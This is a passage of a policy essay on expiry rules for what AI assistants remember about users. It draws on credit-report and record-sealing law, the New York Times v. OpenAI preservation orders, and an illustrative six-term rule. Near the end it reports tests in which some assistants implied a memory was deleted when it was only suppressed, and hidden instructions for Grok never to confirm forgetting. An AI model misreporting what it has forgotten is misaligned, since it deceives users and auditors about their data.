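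A regulator could adjust retention periods more quickly than a legislature and look for failures that no individual would notice. Chien wants states to be responsible for both carrying out automatic sealing and overseeing it, through government audits and an official channel for complaints and corrections. Without such a channel, someone whose record doesn't expire on time has to sue, which brings back most of the burden that automatic sealing was supposed to remove.

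### When a court orders a company to remember

A judge who needs evidence can suspend any of these decisions. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other news organisations joined in. They wanted to search ChatGPT's past answers for copies of their work. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that its users wanted deletion and that many privacy laws provided for it.

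On 13 May 2025 Wang changed course and ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. She noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would save such data without an order, and that the news organisations had suggested the volume of deleted chats was significant.

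The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most businesses that used OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers whose contracts meant OpenAI never stored their data. OpenAI kept the deleted chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

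OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The two sides had agreed to end it, and the court approved this on 9 October in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, most of them news sites.

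The outcome for a user therefore depended on where she lived and what she paid for. Suppose three people each deleted a chat on 1 June 2025, expecting it to be gone by 1 July:

| User | What happened to the deleted chat |
|---|---|
| An American on the Free plan | OpenAI saved it, and the October agreement set no date for deleting it |
| A German on the Free plan | OpenAI saved it, but no longer had to keep it under the October agreement |
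| An American on an Enterprise plan | The order did not apply, so OpenAI's normal 30 days did |

The agreement does not say why it treated European chats differently, though the GDPR is the likely reason.

*Position* concludes that "Courts can override your privacy settings with a single order". That is true, but the order did not give anyone free use of the chats. They disappeared from users' accounts, and OpenAI could use its copies only to meet legal obligations. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was not then giving them to the newspaper or the court. In effect, the order made OpenAI seal the chats instead of deleting them, so they could still leak.

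There is a good case for giving courts this power, because if a promise to users could stop a court from preserving evidence, a company could promise quick deletion to get rid of evidence against itself. An opponent in court may see deletion that OpenAI promised its users as destruction of evidence. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, and their lawyer accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that the accusations included deleting ChatGPT logs.

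A weakness of letting courts decide is that the people whose chats are at stake are usually absent. OpenAI argued for its users' privacy, but it also had its own reasons for not wanting its logs searched. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, out of the tens of billions it keeps in the ordinary course of business. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Stein held that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive method. He thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting use of the chats protected users enough. He also rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps, because ChatGPT's users had given their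 words to OpenAI voluntarily.

In early November 2026 the case was still waiting for a ruling on whether it needed a trial, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A law with a fixed retention period for chats might not have changed what happened in 2025, since Wang's order applied even to deletions required by law. But a court cannot order a company to save a chat it has already deleted, so a shorter retention period would still have left fewer chats for the order to cover.

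### When the model chooses

A judge's order at least comes with a name, a date and some reasons, but users often get none of these when a model saves a detail or loses part of a note while merging it with another.

In open-source systems, outsiders can read the instructions behind these choices. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines them for several AI companions and assistants. Leon's memory program looks for preferences, commitments and facts about the user. In Psycheros, the developer tells the model to choose memories for meaningful experiences, emotional tone and importance to the relationship. The model writes them in the first person, and the user does not confirm them. Ombre-Brain scores each memory for importance, pleasantness and emotional intensity, and gives a reason for keeping it. It archives some low-scoring memories and permanently protects others.

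A developer chose each of these criteria, and they can produce odd results. If emotional intensity makes a memory more likely to be kept, an assistant could remember an anguished chat about late rent longer than a dull one about a new salary, though the salary is more relevant to the man's finances today. Archiving a memory is also closer to sealing a record than to deleting it, unless the archive is later emptied.

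The best argument for letting the model choose is that it makes standards cheap to apply. In Kaplow's comparison, judging each case on its merits under a standard costs more than applying a rule. But a model that already reads every chat could check, for a fraction of a cent, whether each note is still necessary. It could keep a note about a peanut allergy and delete one about a payday loan, which no single cut-off would do.

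So far the evidence does not justify relying on a model to decide when to forget. Fortunate Recall missed more than half of the statements that simulated users explicitly took back, and a model has even less information when a user's circumstances change and the user never mentions it. Because these decisions take little effort to make, a model can also get many millions of them wrong before anyone notices.

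It is also hard to hold anyone to account for the choice. Under the GDPR, the company is responsible for what its software does with personal data, so it cannot blame the model. But the law's special protection against fully automated decisions covers only those with legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing the man a loan because of an old inference might qualify, while suggesting a hostel would not. If he found the note, he could complain that it was inaccurate. He would have more trouble complaining about a note the model had dropped, because most assistants don't give users a list of dropped notes.

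Ombre-Brain stores a reason with each memory. Doing the same here would give him something to dispute, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced the choice. A record of what the model had considered and rejected would be more useful to an auditor, but it would also have to expire, because it would contain the facts the assistant had decided not to keep.

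## What would an expiry rule for AI memory look like?

Several parts of the seven-year rule for debts would be useful in a law on AI memory, but legislators could not simply copy the rule, because credit reports and AI memory hold different information and serve different purposes. A credit report contains dated entries about things that went wrong, which a lender uses to decide whether to give a stranger a loan. When the man in the example asks about a holiday, his assistant draws on his tastes, plans and old projects, and on guesses about him, most of them harmless, to give him a better answer.

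### How far the comparison with credit files goes

A credit bureau can remove a default without changing the rest of the report, because the default has a date, an amount and a creditor. An assistant may infer that someone is a keen cook from a hundred small remarks over two years, which leaves no single date from which to count an expiry period. Users also welcome most of what an assistant stores, and would be annoyed if it forgot their taste for Thai food after seven years. Credit law limits how long bureaus may report missed payments, but not payments made on time, which help the borrower.

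The biggest difference between a credit report and an assistant's memory is who reads it. When the written-off credit card leaves the woman's report, she benefits because a lender who might have refused her can no longer see it there. If the man's assistant forgets that he hates flying, this doesn't protect him from anyone, and he has to tell it again.

AI memory suits an expiry rule well in one respect, because what an assistant saves about a user is typically stored where the company can search it, much like an ordinary database. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that legal duties to show, correct and delete personal data may therefore apply to AI memory as usual.

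That would be less true if memories moved into the model itself. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, built a system at Samsung that writes facts about a user into a small add-on to the model's weights. The add-on has 32 columns of numbers, and each fact goes into two of them. Every column fades at its own rate, which looks like a built-in retention period. But when a new fact goes into a column that an older fact already uses, the new fact's rate replaces the old one. There are 496 possible pairs of columns, and 435 of them avoid both columns of any given fact. If the system spreads facts evenly, the chance that two facts share a column is

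1 − 435/496 ≈ 12%

A note about a report due on Friday could therefore make part of an older note about an allergy fade early, so a company using this design could not promise anyone when a note would expire.

### When memory starts to work like a credit file

People may use one assistant to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen asks what would stop the assistant from using all of this in career advice. Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Users can ignore the advice, but if the assistant leaves out jobs it thinks unsuitable for someone with their blood pressure, they won't know which ones.

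Advertising brings in a second party with its own interests. In Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Bogen warned that without strong privacy protections, the incentive to make money from the information assistants hold about users "will be hard to resist". In her own essay, she adds that companies profit from personalisation even without advertising, because users are less likely to switch to a rival when their assistant is well tailored to them.

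The resemblance becomes close when an assistant acts as an agent and passes information to other companies. In January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), said personal agents could be paying for goods, booking flights and helping with household finances. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes shopping in which a user's agent sends a retailer data including payment methods, loyalty memberships and budget limits. A shop that learns the man's budget can use it to decide which prices and discounts to offer him. The same brief gives a hypothetical example of an agent that submits an outdated medical record with an application, causing its user to lose his benefits.

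Insurance is a worse case. Project Liberty asks in its newsletter what would happen if an AI system inferred coeliac disease from a search for gluten-free restaurants, and the inference then affected the person's health insurance options. The newsletter was discussing *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier*, an essay in which Joshi and Bogen accept that memory has advantages but call for more preparation for its risks. They use the term "information soup" for data from different parts of a person's life that agents combine and pass along. The coeliac inference might be wrong, and an insurer that received it would be a third party using adverse information to make a decision about someone, which is the situation that credit law covers.

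An expiry rule for AI memory should therefore depend mostly on how an item could harm the user and who might receive it. A user's taste for Thai food needs no legal expiry date, but a guess about someone's illness may need one even while it stays inside the assistant. The guess can make the assistant's advice worse, and a later change of settings could send it elsewhere.

### Limits that others have proposed

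Campaigners in the United States have proposed a limit in years, though it applies to chats. In January 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published a model chatbot bill. More than 70 organisations endorsed the approach, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2026) has published a draft for Congress, dated 9 July 2026, that would ban providers from keeping a user's chat log for more than five years unless the law requires it. The draft would also ban them from selling the log.

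If the five years ran from the date of each conversation, a company could keep the man's 2024 questions about payday loans until 2029. Five years is much longer than Gemini's default of 18 months, but ChatGPT and Claude have no fixed limit.

A different clause in the draft might help him sooner, because it has no waiting period. It would stop a provider from using a profile of someone's "personality or behavioral characteristics" beyond what it needs to fulfil an express request. Whether this covers "short of money" is debatable, since being poor is neither a personality trait nor a behaviour. A company could also argue that it needed to estimate his budget to fulfil his request for help with a holiday.

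An expiry rule would need to define "log" carefully, because an assistant may produce pages of hidden reasoning before it replies. Zweifel-Keegan warns in *A view from DC* that a law about a chatbot's inputs and outputs could miss some of what the company stores. He also observed that privacy provisions were less common than safety provisions in the state and federal chatbot bills of early 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that the privacy provisions in state bills ranged from encryption and data minimisation to bans on selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising.

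Other proposals deal with memory more directly but don't specify how long it should last. New America wants assistants to limit by default how long they keep sensitive memories, such as those about health and finance, and to let users extend those limits. It also wants modes without memory for health care, law and government services. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, consider a "rolling expiration date" for everything an agent remembers. They write that it would reduce the risk of misuse, subpoenas and leaks but might delete context that the user later needs. A post published by the OECD suggests default rules that would override platforms' terms of service, and a right to opt out of retention.

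European law might already require consent for AI memory stored on a phone or computer. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies?* that such memory meets the legal test for cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. They doubt that requiring consent would work well, because it would add to an already complicated set of duties. If local memory carried more legal burdens than cloud memory, developers might also move data off users' devices. A consent requirement also wouldn't determine when a memory should expire.

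Some groups would rather have assistants remember more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* proposes a persistent memory that users govern themselves and can carry from one assistant to another. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, presents personalisation as a source of choice for consumers. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects to a Senate bill that combines compulsory family accounts for minors with different levels of data retention, arguing that the bill would "freeze product design at enactment" and treat all chatbots as if they worked the same way. That objection is a good reason to write a rule about outcomes, such as when an inference must stop affecting answers, and to let companies choose how to achieve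 them.

### A rule made from the parts of expiry laws

The rule below is an original illustration that combines parts of existing expiry laws. No government or company has adopted it. It has six terms:

1. The rule covers entries that somebody could hold against the user, such as those about money troubles, illness or problems at work, and the company's own safety flags. It makes no difference whether the user stated the fact or the assistant inferred it. Ordinary tastes and hobbies fall outside the rule.
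2. Each entry carries the date of the latest message that supports it, and the clock starts on that date. Every summary or other copy keeps the same date.
3. Only new evidence from the user, given without a prompt from the assistant, restarts the clock. Retrieving, rewording or mentioning an entry does not.
4. When the period ends, the system deletes the entry and its copies. It may not draw the same kind of conclusion again from messages older than the period, although the user can still read and search them.
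5. Facts whose loss could injure the user, such as allergies, do not expire, and an inference cannot overwrite them.
6. The assistant may not pass a covered entry to advertisers, insurers or other companies' agents unless the user approves it for that purpose.

Suppose the man's assistant stored four items about him between October 2024 and January 2025. He mentioned a peanut allergy while asking for cheap recipes. The assistant inferred a money problem from his questions about payday loans and late rent, and a depressive episode from messages about sleeping badly and avoiding friends. The company's safety software flagged a chat in which he asked how to unlock a second-hand phone he had bought.

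| | Peanut allergy | Money problem | Depressive episode | Safety flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock start | 5 October 2024, when he mentioned it | 20 November 2024, his last question about rent | 15 January 2025, his last message about his mood | 10 January 2025, the date of the chat |
| What renews it | His confirmation | A new money worry that he raises himself | A new message about his mood that he raises himself | Another flag, once a person has checked it |
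| Period | No end date; the assistant asks him to confirm it every two years | 12 months | 3 months | 2 years |
| Kind of forgetting | None unless he deletes it | Deletion | Use ban outside conversations about his health, then deletion | Sealing from the assistant at once, then deletion |
| Exceptions | An agent may tell a restaurant "no peanuts" | He can choose to keep it | He can choose to keep it | Open investigations and legal duties |
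| Check | He can see the entry, and an agent asks about allergies before ordering food if it has none on file | Regular searches for overdue entries, and tests with invented users | The same searches and tests | He can see the flag and contest it |
| In December 2026 | In use | Deleted on 20 November 2025 | Deleted on 15 April 2025 | Sealed until 10 January 2027 |

The terms on dates and renewal have the best evidence. Debt collectors have kept old debts on credit reports by reporting false dates, some memory systems treat a note as fresh whenever they retrieve it, and Kaneko and colleagues found that an assistant's own remarks can lead to the same inference being recorded again. The 12-month and 3-month periods are judgements and aren't based on measurements of how long money trouble or low mood lasts.

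### The allergy, and the danger of forgetting

A single expiry date for all memories would be a bad rule, because forgetting some facts, such as a peanut allergy, could kill someone. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy for privacy reasons, doesn't remember doing so, and later asks it to order lunch. The agent picks a spring roll with peanut sauce, and the user ends up in hospital.

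Assistants can also forget a user's allergy without anyone asking them to. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, studied assistants that run on a phone and have to discard parts of old conversations to save space. They wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentioned two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy or a medicine, among requests about the weather and shopping. The software then cut the stored conversation to a fifth of its size before the user asked about those facts. The model recalled 97% of the facts when it had the whole conversation, but 0 to 1% after the cut, with each of the five methods tested for selecting what to keep.

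The methods failed because they had to cut the conversation before the next question came. When the researchers supplied the question first, the two best methods preserved enough for the model to recall over 80% of the facts. Recall also rose when the software kept more of the conversation. With the most successful method, it reached 43% when the software kept two-fifths and 96.5% when it kept four-fifths, but keeping four-fifths saved very little space.

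Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety-critical facts belong in a separate store that people can inspect. This supports the fifth term of the illustrative rule, though they tested a model's working memory, not the lists of saved memories in ChatGPT or Claude. Their results also show that forgetting need not be disastrous, because in 99% of the failures the assistant asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one. The check in the table therefore requires an agent that orders lunch without a conversation to stop and ask when it has no allergy information.

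The ban on overwriting deals with a different mistake. Loomba and Leong describe a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery because a friend loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much from this request might record that the user is no longer allergic. Under the illustrative rule, only the user could delete the record of his allergy. It is his own information, and he might have good reasons to delete it.

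The list of facts that never expire should be short. Zhu and colleagues tested six kinds: allergies, medicines, doctors, emergency contacts, forbidden foods and appointments. But an appointment is useless once its date has passed, and a person may stop taking a medicine after a week. If companies could exempt anything connected with health, the exception would cover the depressive episode too. The two-year interval for confirming facts on the list is a judgement. Some people outgrow allergies, but users would not want to be asked about them every week.

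### The money problem, and why twelve months

The man last asked about late rent on 20 November 2024, so the note that he is short of money disappears a year later. When he asks about a holiday in December 2026, his assistant has no reason to suggest hostels and night buses. If he had written in March 2025 that he was behind on the rent again, the note would have lasted until March 2026.

A critic could fairly call twelve months arbitrary. One way to make the choice less so is to compare the benefit of a correct note with the harm of a wrong one. A note is worth keeping while

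p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that it is still true, B is the benefit of using it if it is true, and C is the harm of using it if it is not. If the chance starts at p₀ and halves over each half-life h, the time to delete the note is

t = h × log₂(p₀ × (1 + B/C))

With invented values for the benefits and harms, the formula gives very different periods:

| Note | Chance it was true at first | Benefit ÷ harm | How long to keep it |
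|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy, stated | 99% | 1,000 | 10 half-lives |
| Money problem, clear evidence | 90% | 1 | 0.85 half-lives |
| Money problem, thin evidence | 60% | 1 | 0.26 half-lives |
| Depressive episode, clear evidence | 90% | 0.5 | 0.43 half-lives |
| Depressive episode, thin evidence | 60% | 0.5 | Do not store it |

A 12-month limit for the money problem would be right if the evidence was clear and such problems had a half-life of about 14 months. Researchers could measure the half-life by asking users at intervals whether old notes were still true. Even with perfect data, someone would still have to judge how much a patronising holiday suggestion matters compared with a helpful one.

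Having an expiry period often matters more than its exact length. In this example, any period up to two years would have removed the note before the man asked about his holiday. Keeping outdated facts can also lead to wrong answers. In tests by Mullick and Tüzün, a memory system passed 76% of questions when the material it retrieved contained no outdated facts and only 6% when it did. The gap would be smaller in ordinary use, because they wrote every question so that its answer depended on current facts.

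A single expiry period will still be wrong for many people, because one person is short of money for a month and another for a decade. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh used a language model to invent the lives of 909 users over two to four years, with labels showing how long each fact stayed true. The content of a fact explained at most 36% of the variation in how long it stayed true. They designed the lives so that the same kind of fact could last longer for one user than for another, so this figure doesn't measure real people. Their own system also used each user's history to set how long it kept a fact. It correctly recalled a current fact, or answered that it didn't know an expired one, 56% of the time on average across five kinds of fact. A comparable system that stored memories as text did so 50% of the time.

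Personal periods may become practical as these systems improve, but at 56% a fixed limit is still needed as a backstop. The renewal term already partly accounts for differences between people. Someone who is short of money for ten years will probably keep mentioning it, and each mention restarts the clock. If the trouble ends after a month, the wrong note lasts at most a year.

The fourth term addresses the objection that the assistant will infer the same thing again. If it reread the 2024 chats in 2026, any conclusion about the man's finances would still carry a 2024 date and would already have expired. The company would need only the dates of the chats, not a list of forbidden conclusions. For this to work reliably, the system would have to withhold old chats from the model unless the user asked to search them, since an instruction to ignore them might fail. No date rule can prevent a recent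 message from revealing an old problem.

Without the note, the assistant might make a cruder guess from a postcode or a taste for cheap recipes, as some employers seem to do when they cannot see criminal records. But an assistant is already talking to the person, so it can easily ask how much he wants to spend. The assistants that Zhu and colleagues tested nearly always asked, but their users had requested a specific fact that the assistants lacked. An assistant planning a holiday might not detect that anything was missing, so the rule should also ban it from guessing a covered fact from where someone lives.

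Asking the assistant whether it has forgotten something is a poor check. Bogen writes that in her team's tests, some systems' answers suggested that a memory had been removed, and only further questioning produced the answer that it was being suppressed. She doesn't give a failure rate. She also reports that Grok, xAI's assistant, had hidden instructions never to confirm to users that it had forgotten anything. An auditor should instead search the company's storage and publish the share of expired entries that are still there. The auditor could also pose as invented users who mention late rent, then ask for holiday ideas after the expiry period to see whether the late rent still affects the answers. Agan and Starr used invented job applicants in much the same way to detect hiring discrimination.

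### The depressive episode, and people who want to be remembered

The man said only that he was sleeping badly and had not seen his friends, not that he was depressed. The same could be true of a new parent or somebody with noisy neighbours. If a wrong note does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, then under the formula an assistant should store the inference only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be true. Anthropic's default of keeping health topics out of Claude's memory is therefore a reasonable policy for guesses like this, and simpler than any expiry rule.

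Three months is deliberately short for a company that does store them. Mullick and Tüzün's system treats a chronic illness such as diabetes almost like part of someone's identity and lets an acute one such as flu expire. Depression can be either, and an assistant cannot tell which from a few messages. Mullick and Tüzün also decided against a separate category for emotional states because, they reasoned, mood affects how people talk about everything else and is not a type of fact. A note about low mood could similarly affect answers on many subjects, so from the first day the illustrative rule confines it to conversations about his health.

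The waiting period in Europe's cancer laws begins when treatment ends, but nobody certifies the end of a depressive episode that no doctor diagnosed. The only date available is that of his last message about his mood, which is imperfect because a person may stop mentioning depression when it gets worse.

Some people would want the assistant to remember for longer. Someone whose depression returns every winter might find it helpful to hear in October that last year's trouble began with the same bad sleep, but a three-month limit would make that impossible. New America's idea of an opt-in extension would solve this by letting users tell the assistant to keep a note for as long as they liked. The portable memory that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants would too, if users chose its contents.

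However, users rarely change default settings, so many who would benefit from a longer memory would never ask for one. The right default depends on which mistake is worse. Users have to explain themselves again if the assistant forgets too soon, but if it remembers for too long, they may never learn that an old guess about their mental health is shaping its advice. Privacy matters more for a guess about depression, though a legislature could reasonably set the expiry period at six months.

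Notifying him before deletion would be unkind. In Wahmhoff and Lageson's survey, most people with criminal records wanted the state to tell them when it cleared their records, but they already knew about their convictions. A message saying "We are about to delete our note that you seemed depressed" would tell the man something he had never asked to hear. The company could instead list the entry where he can find it if he looks, and delete it without notifying him.

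### The safety flag, and other people's interests

The other three items help the man, but the company keeps the safety flag to protect other people from him. He might want it deleted, but if he really were stealing phones, the public would have reason to want it kept. This makes the flag the closest thing in AI memory to a criminal record. It is more like an arrest than a conviction, because software flagged him as suspicious and nobody has established that he did anything wrong.

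The two-year period follows Anthropic's limit for flagged chats, but here the software's score expires with the chat. If the man had explained in his next message that he had the receipt, he could point to that message for as long as the flag lasted. The drawback is that the company would have no record of the earlier misuse when someone misuses a model once every three years. Studies of time to redemption found that the risk of a new arrest falls as people stay out of trouble, but misuse of chatbots may follow a different pattern, so the choice of two years is a judgement.

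In New York, a new conviction restarts the waiting period for sealing a record. A new flag would do the same here, but only after a person had checked it. Otherwise someone who repairs phones for a living could trigger the same mistaken flag every month and never reach the end of the period. The cost of human review may also discourage a company from flagging chats too readily.

The assistant should not see the flag. If it could, it might treat an ordinary question about a phone contract as suspicious, and the man would not know why. Safety staff could still read the flag, look for a pattern across chats and restrict his account if they confirmed serious misuse. They could also keep the flag past two years for an open investigation or a court order, but they would have to record the reason and review it at set intervals so that the exception did not become permanent.
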